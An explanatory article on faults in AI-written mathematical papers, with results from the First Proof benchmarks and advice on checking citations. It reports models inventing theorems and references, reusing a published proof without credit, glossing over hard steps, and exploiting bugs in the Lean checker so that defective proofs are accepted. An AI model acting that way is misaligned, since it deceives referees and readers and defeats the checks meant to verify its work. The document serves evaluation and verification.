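# Citations, exposition and human editing in AI-generated mathematical papers

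## What a mathematical paper has to do, and what can go wrong when an AI system writes it

An AI-generated mathematical paper is a research paper whose proof, text or both come from an artificial intelligence system, usually a large language model, which is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Some of these papers settle problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades. Readers have also found recurring faults in them. Some references are to works that do not exist or do not contain the result in question. Earlier work goes uncredited, specialists struggle to follow the arguments, and some proofs are wrong. A paper without one of these faults may still have another, so anyone judging such a paper or preparing it for publication needs to check for each.

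Between October 2025 and December 2026, AI systems went from finding old results to writing hundreds of manuscripts (papers as released, before peer review). In October 2025 the news was that a model had found existing solutions to problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős (1913–1996). Soon afterwards models began to settle minor conjectures, according to Boldt (2026), in *Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations*. Boldt then lists the two batches of First Proof, a test of AI systems on unpublished research problems (February and June 2026), the unit distance conjecture (May), and the cycle double cover and Jacobian conjectures (July). OpenAI released "Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science" on 1 August and 722 manuscripts in October. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, long the most famous open problem about prime numbers, was announced on 20 November, according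 to *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (2026).

### Four jobs

A research paper normally has to state a theorem exactly, prove it, credit the earlier work behind it, and let experts understand the argument. A simple theorem that Willem Mantel published in 1907 illustrates all four requirements. It concerns drawings of n dots in which some pairs are joined by a line. Three dots form a triangle if every two of them are joined. Mantel's theorem is that a drawing without triangles has at most n²/4 lines.

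The exact wording of a theorem matters. Suppose lines join some pairs of n dots, and no three dots are all joined to one another. Then there are at most n²/4 lines. This theorem would be false with "fewer than" in place of "at most", because the corners and sides of a square give four dots and four lines with no triangle, and n²/4 is exactly 4 when n is 4.

To prove the theorem, we can pick two dots joined by a line, since there is nothing to prove if the drawing has no lines. No third dot can have a line to both, because that would complete a triangle, so at most n − 2 lines join the other n − 2 dots to the pair. Those other dots form a smaller drawing without triangles, and if the theorem holds for smaller drawings, they have at most (n − 2)²/4 lines among themselves. Adding the line between the pair gives a total of at most (n − 2)²/4 + (n − 2) + 1, which equals n²/4. Each round of the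 argument removes two dots, so it needs two starting cases, n = 1 and n = 2, which are both obvious.

A later paper that relies on this bound should name Mantel and cite a source that proves it. Naming him is fair, since mathematicians' careers depend heavily on credit for their theorems. The citation is also part of the paper's argument. The paper does not prove the bound itself, so its proof is incomplete if the reader cannot find a proof of the bound through the citation.

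The algebra shows that the bound is true, and the remark about the third dot explains why. An expert needs to understand that remark, not just check the sum, to try the idea on other problems.

When people wrote all the papers, these jobs tended to go together, because someone who found a hard proof had usually read the literature and could explain the idea. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, makes a similar point about the goals of mathematics in general. Progress on one goal used to bring progress on the others, so mathematicians could reward solving problems without stating the other goals. Tao expects AI to weaken this link, and there are already signs of it. A public database of Erdős's problems holds dozens of AI-generated proofs. Many are probably correct, but for a substantial number, no expert has volunteered to check them, and several people who submitted proofs have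 said they are not qualified to check them.

A correct proof can also fail to credit its sources properly. In the second batch of First Proof, three AI systems solved a problem in discrete geometry by adapting a proof that the problem's contributor had already published. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues report in *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) that several of the solutions reused the earlier paper's terminology, and even its labels, without citing it. They write that this would have counted as plagiarism if a human author had done it.

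A paper can also read well and be wrong. Kontorovich calculated in *The Shape of Math To Come* (September 2025) that a system that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 0.004% chance of producing a correct proof that needs 1,000 independent steps in a row. By July 2026, the mathematician Timothy Gowers thought false but plausible proofs had become less of a problem, because the best models made things up much less and computer checking was improving (*Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration*). Kontorovich's calculation still explains why a low error rate per step can be too high for a long argument.

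### Five kinds of fault

The table defines the faults that matter most in AI-written papers. The examples come from an imaginary manuscript meant to prove Mantel's theorem.

| Fault | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated reference | A citation to a work, theorem or page that does not exist | For the bound on the smaller drawing, the manuscript cites Theorem 3.4 of a 1931 article by "Lindqvist". There is no such article. |
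| Non-supporting reference | A citation to a real work that does not contain the claimed result, or contains a weaker one | The manuscript cites a real article for the bound n²/4. The article proves only n²/3. |
| Missing attribution | Use of an earlier idea, argument or notation without credit to its source | The manuscript removes the dots in pairs just as a textbook does, with the textbook's letters, and mentions neither the textbook nor Mantel. |
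| Weak exposition | Order, emphasis, notation or overview that makes the argument hard to follow | The manuscript spends a page on multiplying out (n − 2)², then asserts "by standard arguments" that the other dots send at most n − 2 lines to the pair. |
| Mathematical error | A false statement, or a step that does not follow | The manuscript checks the starting case n = 2 and forgets n = 1, so it proves nothing about odd numbers of dots. |

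The categories overlap. If the cited article proves only n²/3, the reference is non-supporting, and the manuscript's argument has a gap until someone supplies the stronger bound. Some faults are also easier to find than others. A few minutes of searching will raise strong doubts about Lindqvist's article, but only a reader who knows the textbook, or looks for something like it, will notice that it is missing.

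The example of weak exposition matches what referees describe in real AI-written proofs. Abouzaid and colleagues found proofs that gave routine parts in meticulous detail but glossed over the most difficult steps, sometimes with the same appeal to "standard arguments". Boldt suspects that training is the cause, because routine steps recur often in the text a model learns from and new ideas do not. This is plausible, but no experiment supports it yet. The problem is more than stylistic, because readers get the least detail at the step where a mistake would do the most damage.

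### Referees and proof checkers

There are two kinds of check for such faults, one human and one mechanical. When an author submits a paper to a journal, an editor sends it to one or more referees, who are experts that read it and report on it. The editor then accepts the paper, rejects it or asks for changes. A verdict of "minor revisions" means that the paper is essentially right and that its faults can be fixed without another review. Abouzaid and colleagues, who modelled their grading on journals, applied this standard to mathematical gaps by asking referees whether a mathematician who knew the field could repair the gap so reliably that nobody would need to check the repair. The forgotten case n = 1 passes that test easily, but a missing reason for the central step might not.

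Referees are volunteers, and there are not enough of them. In June 2026 Scientific American's *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use* reported that journal editors were receiving more AI proofs than they could vet. Experienced readers have always used shortcuts to judge papers. Kontorovich's examples are the quality of the writing, whether an author applies techniques in standard ways, and how well the paper handles extreme cases. These signals help readers tell a careful author from a careless one, but they help much less when one machine produces a hundred papers a day in the same polished style and ninety-nine of them are correct.

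A proof assistant does the mechanical check. The most important one here is Lean, a programming language and proof checker that accepts a proof only if every step follows from stated axioms, and otherwise reports an error. Leonardo de Moura began developing it at Microsoft Research. To use Lean, a person or an AI system writes a formalization, which is a translation of the theorem and its proof into Lean's language. Users don't have to start from the axioms every time, because they can build on Mathlib, a large public library of results already proved in Lean.

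Lean would reject the imaginary manuscript's proof until someone supplied the case n = 1. It would not help with Lindqvist, the uncredited textbook or the page of needless algebra. Lean also checks the proof only against the formal statement that the user typed in. If the formal definition of a triangle is slightly off, Lean can certify a correct proof of a different theorem, so someone has to compare the formal statement with the one in the paper, a check known as statement matching. Boldt adds that language models have found bugs in Lean's kernel, the core program that does the checking, and have used them to get defective proofs accepted. Boldt still considers a formalized proof much more likely to be correct than a long, novel argument in ordinary prose, and wants authors who report AI-found results to provide a formalized proof.

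### The Leiden Declaration

Referees and proof checkers find faults, but mathematicians need professional rules to establish who is responsible for those faults when a machine wrote the paper. The most widely supported attempt at such rules is the Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics (2026). It grew out of a conference at Leiden University's Lorentz Center in September 2025. A working group of 16 people drafted it over the following eight months and published it on 2 June 2026. The International Mathematical Union (IMU), the worldwide body of national mathematical communities, endorsed it the same day, and more than 4,400 people have signed it.

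Most of its 23 recommendations concern wider matters, such as funding, training data and regulation, but three demands directly address the faults above. First, human authors alone are responsible for the correctness of the arguments and for the "completeness and accuracy of citations to relevant prior work". Second, because automated tools are known to attribute ideas badly, authors must make an active effort to find and credit the sources that made a result possible. Third, if they cannot attribute a result satisfactorily, they should say so in the publication.

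So an author cannot blame the model for Lindqvist's article, and cannot stop at the references the model supplied. Christoph Sorger, the IMU's Secretary General, interprets the text the same way, writing in the IMU's newsletter (2026) that the use of AI increases the need for careful citation. The Declaration gives individual authors no separate recommendation about clear writing, and only suggests that professional organizations might require human descriptions of the central arguments. Boldt would go further and require authors to write an explanation of any result that a model found.

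Compliance with the Leiden Declaration is voluntary. *The crisis of AI-generated mathematics* (2026), an essay that calls for total opposition to AI in mathematics, describes the Declaration as an opt-in statement with "generous room for interpretation". The Executive Committee of the European Mathematical Society (EMS) decided not to endorse the Declaration and, in the EMS's *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), asked for more attention to the opportunities that AI may create.

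Within weeks, the mathematician David Bachman raised a deeper objection. In *The Leiden Declaration*, Bachman (2026) accepts the Declaration's values but finds its recommendations "more concerned with preserving the culture of mathematics than its values". One example is credit. Mathematicians customarily cite the works they use directly, not the works those relied on. As machine-written proofs pile up between new results and old human ones, human names will drop out of bibliographies even if every author follows the Declaration to the letter. Bachman also thinks that losing some credit may be acceptable in exchange for faster discovery, whereas the Declaration suggests that its values may be worth a delay. His last example is a proof, say 10 billion lines long, that a machine has found and verified but no human could read in a lifetime. He asks whether mathematicians should reject it, and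 finds no answer in the Declaration.

The point about indirect citation is correct, and the Declaration has no remedy for it. The problem is also much older than AI, since papers that use Pythagoras's theorem do not cite Euclid. On credit more generally, Gowers, who attended the Leiden workshop and chose not to sign, agrees with much of Bachman's view. If AI systems one day read the literature, solve problems and formalize the solutions unaided, Gowers thinks humans will have nothing left to take credit for, and suspects that people might get used to theorems without owners, as they have to stars without names. For now, though, Gowers is "very much in favour" of efforts to credit the ideas that an AI may have used.

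A better defence of the citation clauses is that they serve readers as well as giving credit. Even if nobody cared who first proved the n²/4 bound, a reader of a paper that depends on it would still need to find a proof. Accurate references would therefore still be needed if the present system of rewards ended, though there would be less reason to track down every uncredited source. The objection also needs customs and values to be easier to separate than they are. Gowers worries most about the loss of mathematical culture, meaning the expertise that living mathematicians share and without which nobody could use the literature.

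Tao's rule of thumb for unreadable proofs is that authors should not publish a result unless they can show that they could give a clear, correct and properly attributed expert-level talk on it. He also considers a proof that no human can explain incomplete, even after formal verification. The rule fits the Declaration's account of proof, which includes understanding why a theorem is true, but it is stricter than anything the Declaration recommends. One drawback is that Bachman's 10-billion-line proof would fail Tao's test even though the theorem would still be true.

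## Scoring correctness, exposition and attribution separately

In June and October 2026, First Proof asked expert referees to judge AI-written proofs on the three qualities in Tao's test: correctness, clear explanation and attribution. In June the editors combined the referees' opinions into one verdict per proof, and in October they scored each quality separately.

### The second batch: one verdict per proof

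The first batch, in February 2026, had no formal grading. According to Harvard FAS, the organizers found some answers nearly impossible to vet. For the second batch, Abouzaid and colleagues ran every AI system themselves and recruited referees. Nature called it the first test to combine research-level questions, problems from outside the training data and formal grading by mathematicians.

The ten problems came from mathematicians who had already solved them, with proofs of at most eight pages that had never been made public. In April the contributors tried their candidate problems on several models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with a limit of 30 minutes. The organizers then dropped two problems, one because a model immediately reduced it to a known result and the other because a model found a paper that quickly led to the answer. None of the models solved any of the remaining ten,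 so the set leans towards problems that were hard for AI models that spring.

Four systems took part. OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro ran on its own, from a single prompt asking for a complete proof with careful citations. The other three were harnesses, which are programs that call one or more AI models repeatedly, for example to draft, check and revise a proof. ProofCouncil, from a team mostly at ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, and the UCLA Moonshot Harness both relied mainly on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. Princeton's Momus used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each system had 24 hours and no human help. ProofCouncil returned nothing for Problem 6 because of repeated errors on OpenAI's servers, which left 39 answers to grade.

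Thirty referees, three for each problem, met at Harvard on 4 and 5 June. The answers carried random animal names, so the referees did not know which system had written which. Two or three referees read each answer. They gave most weight to correctness, and also commented on novelty, exposition and citations. The editors then chose one of four verdicts:

- Essentially flawless: the referees disagree only about style.
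- Minor revisions: there are a few errors that are easy to correct.
- Major revisions: the strategy may work, but carrying it out needs significant repair.
- Reject: the strategy is not clearly salvageable.

Of the 39 answers, 17 passed, with five judged essentially flawless and 12 needing minor revisions. Three needed major revisions, and the editors rejected the other 19. ProofCouncil had passing answers to six problems, the UCLA harness and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro to five each, and Momus to one. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing answer.

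A system can pass without solving a problem completely. Problem 3 was to determine for which probabilities a certain inequality holds, and its contributors could prove the inequality only for probabilities up to 10⁻⁴⁶. ProofCouncil passed despite missing that range. It proved the inequality for two other infinite families of values, one of them apparently new. The human effort behind a problem did not predict the results either. Problem 6 had taken two mathematicians four to five months of serious work, and two systems gave essentially flawless answers. Larry Guth, who contributed Problem 4, had spent about a third of his working time on it for two weeks, and no system made substantial progress.

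ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cost $117 for all ten problems. Momus cost about $1,014, ProofCouncil $3,186 and the UCLA harness $4,799. The UCLA harness passed the same five problems as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro alone, at 41 times the cost. ProofCouncil did better, passing two problems that ChatGPT 5.5 Pro failed alone.

### Citation faults behind the June pass rates

The editors told referees that a comprehensible and mathematically correct proof should never receive a verdict worse than minor revisions, "however bad the exposition or citations". This rule is sensible for a test of problem solving, because without it a correct proof with a poor bibliography could have received the same verdict as a proof with a serious gap.

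The drawback of the rule is that the pass rate contains almost no information about citations. An answer with a small mathematical slip and excellent references gets minor revisions, and so does a correct answer that copies its main argument without credit. ProofCouncil's answer to Problem 2, the discrete geometry problem, passed even though it was one of the uncredited adaptations of the contributor's published proof. The UCLA harness's answer to Problem 7 also passed, although the referees agreed that it was below publication standard.

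Abouzaid and colleagues also list the reference faults that referees found in each answer. A fault is "missing" if the answer failed to cite a relevant work, and "incorrect" if it gave a citation that was wrong, was fabricated or did not support the claim. The table totals their entries for each system.

| System | Answers | Passes | Missing only | Incorrect only | Both | Answers with a fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
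| ProofCouncil | 9 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | 10 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 10 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Momus | 10 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 39 | 17 | 11 | 8 | 4 | 23 |

Referees found reference faults in at least 23 of the 39 answers. The number rises to 24 if we include ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's answer to Problem 4, because the editors' written decision describes a theorem that the model invented.

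Reference faults were at least as common in the answers that passed as in the rest. Eleven of the 17 passing answers had one, compared with 12 of the 22 others (13 counting the invented theorem). Even among the five essentially flawless answers, two failed to cite something relevant.

The kind of fault did differ. Ten of the 17 passing answers had missing references, but only three had incorrect ones. Among the 22 other answers, five had missing references and nine had incorrect ones. The likely reason is that an incorrect reference often leaves a step unjustified, because the cited theorem does not exist or is too weak, and the answer may then fail on correctness. Omitting a reference usually leaves the proof intact. Referees may also have spent less time looking for omissions in answers they were going to reject. Either way, selecting for correct proofs seems to remove many of the incorrect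 references but few of the omissions, so it is still worth searching for uncredited earlier work when a proof is known to be correct.

Missing and incorrect references also followed different patterns across the systems. ProofCouncil, the UCLA harness and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro each had four answers with missing references. The two harnesses each had only two answers with incorrect references, while ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had six, or seven counting the invented theorem. Both harnesses tried to check citations, which might explain the difference. A program can look up a cited reference, but to notice an omission it has to find a paper that the draft does not name. The numbers are too small to establish this explanation, but it would be worth testing.

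Momus had the fewest answers with reference faults, but this doesn't show that it cited well, because the editors rejected nine of its ten answers. Some tried to prove false statements, and others were openly partial. An answer that never reaches the hard part of a problem needs fewer citations, and a referee who finds a false claim on the first page has little reason to check the bibliography. Momus's answer to Problem 9 had no bibliography, and its one citation was to the wrong paper. Momus's developers also reported signs that timeouts or similar technical problems had corrupted the run. Its only pass was on Problem 7, where no reference faults are listed for any system.

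The list records whether an answer had a fault, but not how many citations the answer contained or how serious the fault was. On Problem 9, ProofCouncil put the right works in its bibliography but did not cite them where it used them. That answer is marked "missing", as is ProofCouncil's answer to Problem 2, which contained an uncredited adaptation.

### The third batch: three scores and a penalty

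For October, First Proof replaced the four verdicts with separate scores for correctness, exposition and attribution. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) again used ten unpublished problems and about 30 referees who did not know which system had written which answer, but the human proofs could now be up to 12 pages long. The number of systems rose to five:

- GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, working alone.
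- ProofCouncil, now built on GPT-6 Astra together with models from Anthropic and Google.
- MerLean, another academic harness, also built on OpenAI models.
- Siege, a harness from Anthropic that runs on Claude Opus 5.5.
- Humanize, which runs on Kimi K3, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run).

In *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), two or three referees read each answer, and the correctness score was the average of their ratings on a scale from −1 to 1. A score of 0.5 or more counted as correct, and an unanswered problem scored zero.

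The negative scores were meant to discourage bluffing, since in June a system lost nothing by submitting a bad proof. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one scores −1, and a system estimates that its answer is right with probability p. The expected score for submitting is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, which is above zero only if p is above one half. A system that can estimate its own reliability should therefore decline problems it is more likely to get wrong than right. Siege declined five of the ten problems and got three of the other five right, which is a much better record than "3 of 10" suggests.

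ProofCouncil gave correct answers to nine problems, GPT-6 Astra to seven, MerLean to four, Siege to three and Humanize to none. Every problem had a correct answer from at least one system. Humanize cost about $2,000, and according to First Proof (2026), all its answers contained major errors.

Scores for attribution and exposition were lower. Referees judged the citations adequate in seven of ProofCouncil's ten answers and in four of GPT-6 Astra's. ProofCouncil was the top system, but a third of its answers had a negative average score for exposition. First Proof concluded that the leading models cite the literature "substantially better than before" but that exposition is still generally weak.

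These totals also limit how many correct answers can have had adequate citations. GPT-6 Astra gave seven correct answers. Four of its answers had adequate citations and six did not, so between three and six of the correct ones lacked them. For ProofCouncil, the range is two or three of nine. In June, four of ProofCouncil's six passing answers had a reference fault, as did four of ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's five. ProofCouncil therefore seems to have improved. The OpenAI model may have improved as well, but if the true figure is near six of seven, its correct answers were about as badly referenced as before.

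ProofCouncil cost $1,888 and GPT-6 Astra cost $36. For the extra $1,852, ProofCouncil produced two more correct answers and three more with adequate citations. Anyone planning to publish the result may find this price reasonable, since a mathematician's time is also expensive. First Proof raises the concern that the cost of computing could become a barrier to basic research in mathematics.

### The limits of twenty problems

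Announcements of AI-generated proofs usually leave out the failures. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom call them "a numerator without a denominator", often with an unknown cost and an unknown amount of human help. First Proof avoids these problems because it fixed the questions in advance, graded every answer, recorded the costs and ran the systems without human guidance. It therefore gives good evidence that AI systems can solve some research problems unaided, and that a correct answer often comes with inadequate references.

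It gives much weaker evidence about rates and trends. The table compares the two entrants that took part in both rounds, treating OpenAI's current model in each round as the same entrant.

| | ProofCouncil, June | ProofCouncil, October | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, June | GPT-6 Astra, October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing or correct answers | 6 of 9 | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| References | No fault listed in 3 of 9 | Adequate in 7 of 10 | No fault listed in 2 of 10 | Adequate in 4 of 10 |
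| Cost | $3,186 | $1,888 | $117 | $36 |

First Proof says that ProofCouncil and the OpenAI model each gained two correct answers between the rounds. For ProofCouncil, that figure is correct only if its June total was seven. The June report records six passes, but its editors thought ProofCouncil would plausibly have produced an essentially flawless answer to Problem 6 if the server errors had not occurred. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* gave the best system's score as "six or seven".

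Almost everything else also changed between June and October. The problems were new and allowed longer proofs, the models were newer, and wrong answers now carried a penalty. The tests for references differed too, so a referee in June might have noted one omitted paper in an answer whose citations a referee in October would have called adequate. Web search also matters for finding sources, and Jiang and colleagues report that only GPT-6 Astra, ProofCouncil and MerLean had it in October.

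The choice of problems probably has a large effect on citation scores. In June, all four systems had reference faults on Problems 3, 5 and 9, which account for 12 of the 23 faulty answers. Problem 7, which had none, concerned a newly defined object with little literature to cite. More problems like this would have raised every system's citation score.

Ten problems are also a small sample. If GPT-6 Astra's ten answers were a random sample of its work, four with adequate citations would be compatible with a long-run rate anywhere between about 17% and 69% (95% confidence interval). ProofCouncil's lead in correct answers, nine to seven, is also weak evidence that it is better. It solved three problems that GPT-6 Astra did not and missed one that GPT-6 Astra solved. If the two were equally good and each of these four differences were a coin toss, a split of three to one or wider would happen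 10 times in 16.

The scores also do not carry over to other kinds of problem or grading. All the First Proof problems had short human solutions, whereas Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 Erdős problems that were still open in August 2026. They required a proof or disproof in Lean, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of them, and the other four AI systems solved none. Jiang and colleagues' own harness recorded solutions to nine of the October problems, but a language model inside the harness judged them. Jiang and colleagues warn against ranking the harness with the refereed systems.

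### A scoring sheet

A reader can score correctness, exposition and attribution separately for any paper. The sheet below uses a scale from −1 to 1, as First Proof did in October. It splits attribution into two rows because incorrect and missing references followed different patterns in June. The descriptions in the cells are a suggested standard and do not come from First Proof.

| | 1 | 0 | −1 |
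|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Every step holds, or a specialist could repair any gap without a second review | The strategy looks sound, but a gap needs substantial work | The theorem depends on a false claim, or the paper omits the central step |
| References given | Every source that the proof needs contains the result at full strength | The source contains the result, but the paper gives the wrong theorem number or location | A source that the proof needs does not exist or does not contain the result |
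| Credit for earlier work | A search finds no uncredited source for the main ideas | The bibliography lists the source, but the text does not cite it where it uses the idea | The paper takes an argument, notation or terminology from a work that it never credits |
| Exposition | A specialist can state the main idea and explain the hardest step | A specialist can confirm each step but cannot say why the proof works | A specialist cannot follow the hardest step |

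Readers should write "not checked" where they have not looked, because a zero would suggest that they had. For the references, it helps to note how many they checked and how many the proof depends on, because finding three sound references means much more if the proof depends on three than if it depends on forty.

The four scores should stay separate, since a good score for correctness does not make up for a missing credit. However, one kind of citation error also affects the correctness score. If the proof needs a result that the cited source does not contain, the paper cannot score 1 for correctness until someone supplies a proof or a better source, unless the missing argument is too routine to need review.

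Two of ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's answers from June show that an answer can score well on one row and badly on another. Its answer to Problem 6 was essentially flawless and would score 1 for correctness. It would lose marks for credit, because it omitted a relevant reference, and probably for exposition, because one referee found the ideas behind the proof "stripped out". Its answer to Problem 8 was mostly clear, but at the crucial step it gave a vague paragraph and citations irrelevant to the claim, so it would score −1 for both correctness and references.

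## Checking that each cited source exists and says what is claimed

To fill in the scoring sheet's row for references, a reader has to check every source that the proof needs. There are four steps:

1. Confirm that the work exists.
2. Find the cited theorem in it.
3. Compare the theorem with the use that the paper makes of it. This means comparing both the hypotheses, which are the conditions under which the theorem holds, and the conclusion.
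4. If the source fails any of these checks, decide whether the proof stands without it.

In many fields, a citation adds background or one more piece of evidence, so a paper's main finding can often hold even if a citation is bad. In mathematics, a cited theorem is often part of the proof, and confirming that the source exists does not show that this part is sound. The last three steps therefore matter more in mathematics than in most fields.

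Sometimes a proof depends entirely on one cited theorem. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's answer to First Proof's Problem 4 contained a "Quoted Theorem" that was essentially equivalent to the problem, from which the required result followed trivially. It cited Proposition 9.1 of a paper by Larry Guth, who had contributed the problem, as the source. According to Abouzaid and colleagues, Guth's paper exists but contains no such statement.

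### Does the work exist?

The first step is to search for the title, open the work itself, and compare its authors, year and journal with the bibliography. This usually takes a few minutes per reference. A search result alone is not enough. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a growing number of nonexistent publications that appear in Google Scholar only because other papers cite them.

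References in published papers can also be invented. Zhao and colleagues traced 2,241 biology preprints with suspect references to their journal versions, and estimate that 85.3% of the invented references remained.

These findings come from an audit of 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from arXiv (preprints in mathematics, physics and computing), bioRxiv (biology preprints), SSRN (working papers in social science, law and the humanities) and PubMed Central (peer-reviewed journal articles). Zhao and colleagues estimate that papers in these four collections contained 146,932 hallucinated citations in 2025, assuming the trends up to August continued through December.

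The audit used a program to extract the title from each reference and search for it in an index built from Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, two large databases of scholarly work. The program matched 95.1% of the references. A language model then removed entries that were probably not academic works. After a second attempt at extracting the titles, 1.54% remained unmatched. The last stage was a search of Google Scholar.

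Some real works still had no match, for example because of odd formatting or gaps in the databases. The unmatched share had been fairly stable until ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so Zhao and colleagues used that earlier level as a baseline and counted only the excess as invented. This gives an estimate for the whole collection but does not identify which references are invented.

By August 2025 the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central. Zhao and colleagues plot mathematics separately but don't state a rate for it. They describe the rates in computer science and social science as markedly higher than in other fields. The arXiv figure includes computer science, so the rate for mathematics is probably below 0.39%. However, they warn that their method may miss cases in heavily mathematical documents.

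These percentages are not rates for AI-generated papers, because the collections include many papers that people wrote without AI. Most of the increase came from papers in which only a small share of the references had no match. That finding is more useful than the percentages to someone checking a single manuscript, because spot checks are poor at finding a few invented references among many real ones. If one reference in a list of 40 is invented, a reader who checks five at random has a one-in-eight chance of finding it.

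### Why title searches miss most bad citations in proofs

A title search can show that a cited work exists, but not that it contains the theorem attributed to it. Guth's paper would pass, and so would a paper that proves a weaker theorem than the one claimed. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They think citing a real work for a claim it does not contain is the more common problem, and they know of no reliable way to detect it automatically.

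First Proof's June results suggest that this limit is serious for mathematics. The editors' written decisions on the 39 answers describe an invented theorem, an invented definition and several results credited to the wrong source, but no invented paper or book, so a program that only matched titles might have found no problem with any of the bibliographies.

A program would have to do much more to catch these faults. It would need the full text of the source, and it would have to find the right theorem, recognize when two statements in different notation mean the same thing, and notice small differences, since changing one word can make a theorem false.

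### Finding the theorem and comparing it

To check that a source says what is claimed, the reader needs a theorem number or a page. A wrong number is a minor fault if the theorem is elsewhere in the same work, as happened with one citation in ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's answer to Problem 9. ProofCouncil's answer to the same problem did not cite its sources where it used them, and it made them harder to find by calling some results from recent papers "standard". A reader should treat an unsupported "standard" or "well known" as a missing citation and look for the source.

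A source's date can sometimes quickly show that it doesn't say what is claimed. Momus's answer to Problem 10 relied on an invented definition of "proper proximality", the property to be proved. It cited a paper written before anyone had defined that property for the objects in question.

Models have invented results for as long as people have tested them on research mathematics. *IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 39 research-level problems, and each problem's author graded the answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, then a leading Google model, invoked non-existent results in 50% of its answers, although it could search the web. Models often confidently presented a false step as a consequence of a "well-known result". Companies have replaced those models several times since, so the 50% figure is weak evidence of a current system's error rate.

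Readers can also mistake a real result for a fabricated one. For a later version of the benchmark, Schmitt and colleagues had several people grade the same answers to 18 questions. In 74.4% of comparisons, two graders agreed on whether an answer contained hallucinated facts. When graders disagreed about the overall grade, it was sometimes because the second grader did not know that a cited result existed and applied, and so marked the solution wrong. A reader who cannot find a theorem should therefore record "not found" and ask the author for its exact location before calling it fabricated.

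Once the reader has found the theorem, the third step is to compare it with the claim. Suppose the imaginary manuscript on Mantel's theorem cites a source for the bound of n²/4 lines. The source proves the bound for drawings whose dots fall into two groups, with lines only between the groups. Such drawings never contain triangles, but some other drawings without triangles, such as a pentagon, cannot be split into two groups in this way. The source reaches the same conclusion as Mantel's theorem under a narrower hypothesis, so it does not cover all the drawings that the manuscript needs.

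On Problem 2, Momus applied a correct theorem where its hypothesis did not hold. The theorem is about paper bands, which bend without stretching, but Momus used it for maps that stretch and shrink the surface.

ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's answer to Problem 5 reached the wrong conclusion. The problem asked whether a certain random process has at most one invariant measure, which is a probability distribution that stays the same as the process runs. The answer cited a result as if it held everywhere, when it holds only almost everywhere, meaning outside a set of probability zero. The answer described the stronger version as the "key point", so the bad citation concealed the central difficulty. All three referees recommended rejection, and the editors thought a non-expert would have struggled to isolate the error.

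### Fatal and repairable faults

The fourth step is the hardest because the reader has to judge the mathematics as well as the source. Two answers from June had very different outcomes.

Problem 3 concerns coins that each land heads with probability p and whose weights add up to 1. The problem is to find the values of p for which the heads have total weight at least p with probability at least p, however the weight is divided among the coins. Some values are easy to rule out. If p is 0.4 and there are three coins of weight 1/3, the heads weigh at least 0.4 only when two or more coins land heads, which has probability 0.352, less than the required 0.4. The hard part is to prove the inequality for p up to 1/3, where it may always hold.

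The UCLA harness's answer, submission 3B, handled the easy values correctly. The rest of its proof depended on two intermediate results, Lemmas 3 and 4. Lemma 3 was a comparison theorem, and Lemma 4 was an estimate for the binomial distribution, which describes the number of heads in a series of identical coin tosses. The answer presented both as consequences of published work, but neither seems to appear in the cited sources, and the answer gave no valid derivation. The referees then found an explicit counterexample to Lemma 3, so a better reference could not have repaired the proof. All three referees recommended rejection.

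ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's answer to Problem 3 also relied on results that were not in its cited sources, in this case a comparison lemma and a binomial estimate. The referees noted that even a slightly weaker version of the comparison lemma would give a form of Csóka's conjecture, which was an open problem. If a supposedly known lemma would settle an open problem, either someone has recently solved the problem or the citation is wrong.

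The similarity between the two answers is also a reason for caution in using one AI system to confirm another. The UCLA harness runs on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, so its mistake was not independent. In 2025, Schmitt and colleagues had also seen different models sometimes take the same false shortcut, which gave the impression of a consensus.

The second case is ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's answer to Problem 2, submission 2C. The problem is a variant of the question of how short a strip of paper can be, relative to its width, and still twist into a Möbius band. Half of the proof is showing that bands close to the theoretical limit exist. The answer relied on a smooth embedding of a band, meaning a smooth way to place it in space without stretching it or letting it cross itself, and credited the embedding to Michael Sadowsky. But Sadowsky's construction is only C¹, not smooth.

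A surface is C¹ if its direction changes continuously from point to point. It is smooth if its curvature and every higher rate of change also change continuously. A curve can likewise be C¹ without being smooth. Where a straight road enters a circular bend, its direction changes continuously but its curvature jumps. A theorem that provides a C¹ band therefore does not provide a smooth one.

Benjamin Halpern and Charles Weaver published a construction of a smooth band in 1977, so the author only needs to change the reference. If no one had constructed one, the answer would have had a gap. The faulty reference did not lower the referees' verdict, which was minor revisions.

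In both cases the cited source lacked the result, but only one of the results was true and proved elsewhere. A reader can therefore choose a remedy based on what is known about the statement the proof needs, as in the table below.

| The statement that the proof needs | What to do | Example from June | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
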